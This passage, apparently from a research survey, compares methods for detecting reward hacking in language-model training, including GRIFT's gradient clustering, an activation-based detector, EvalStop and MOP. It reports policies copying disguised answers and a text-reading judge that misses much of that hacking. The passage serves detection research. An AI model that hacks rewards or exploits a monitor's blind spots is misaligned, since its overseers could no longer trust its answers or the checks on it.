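*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks for reward hacking in the policy's own computations, in settings where the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. For each piece of reasoning, its method, GRIFT, computes the gradient, which is the change to the policy's weights that would make that text more likely. GRIFT compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers and sorts the results into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 typical examples from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking.

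Wang and colleagues have a better ground truth than a judge's opinion. In the maths and coding tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer in a disguised form. They replaced it with a wrong one, and if the policy's answer then became wrong, the policy had been copying. On code, GRIFT reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 80%, against 60% for an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short and 10% for a language model that reads the reasoning. Clustering the policy's hidden states, or training a linear classifier on them, did worse than GRIFT at most training steps. GRIFT is much slower than MOP, taking 2.8 minutes per sample on average, and it fails when over 90% of answers are hacked, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

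One of their checks is relevant to the labels behind CSI and MOP. In the coding task, the language model judged 94% to 100% of the examples from the "honest" cluster to be honest, but the replacement test found that only 55% to 59% of the cluster was. This may be partly because the judge saw the most typical examples, but a judge that reads only the text evidently misses a lot of hacking. GPT-4 had an easier task in Miao and colleagues' experiments, since repetition and needless refusals are visible in the text. The answers it called normal may still include subtler exploits, and nobody knows whether the latent codes of those exploits stand out.

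*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a detector that works while the policy is still writing, so it gives an earlier warning than a test on finished answers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both copies, then trained a classifier on the autoencoder features to estimate whether an answer involves hacking. But the detector needs examples of hacking in advance, and the classifier may partly learn to tell the two fine-tuned copies apart.

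*EvalStop* (2026) takes the most direct approach. It stops a training run when scores on a separate evaluation indicate overoptimization, without using internal representations. In simulated workloads that mixed healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of its stops were correct, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs. Two simpler rules did worse in the simulation. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended far too many healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught about half as many reward-hacking runs as *EvalStop* did.

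MOP has not been tested in that kind of comparison. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training a Llama2-7B policy against the standard reward model. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, the resulting policy beat both the policy trained without early stopping and the one trained with a KL penalty. But almost any early stop helps a policy that overoptimizes late in training, so the result does not show whether MOP works better than stopping after, say, 500 steps.
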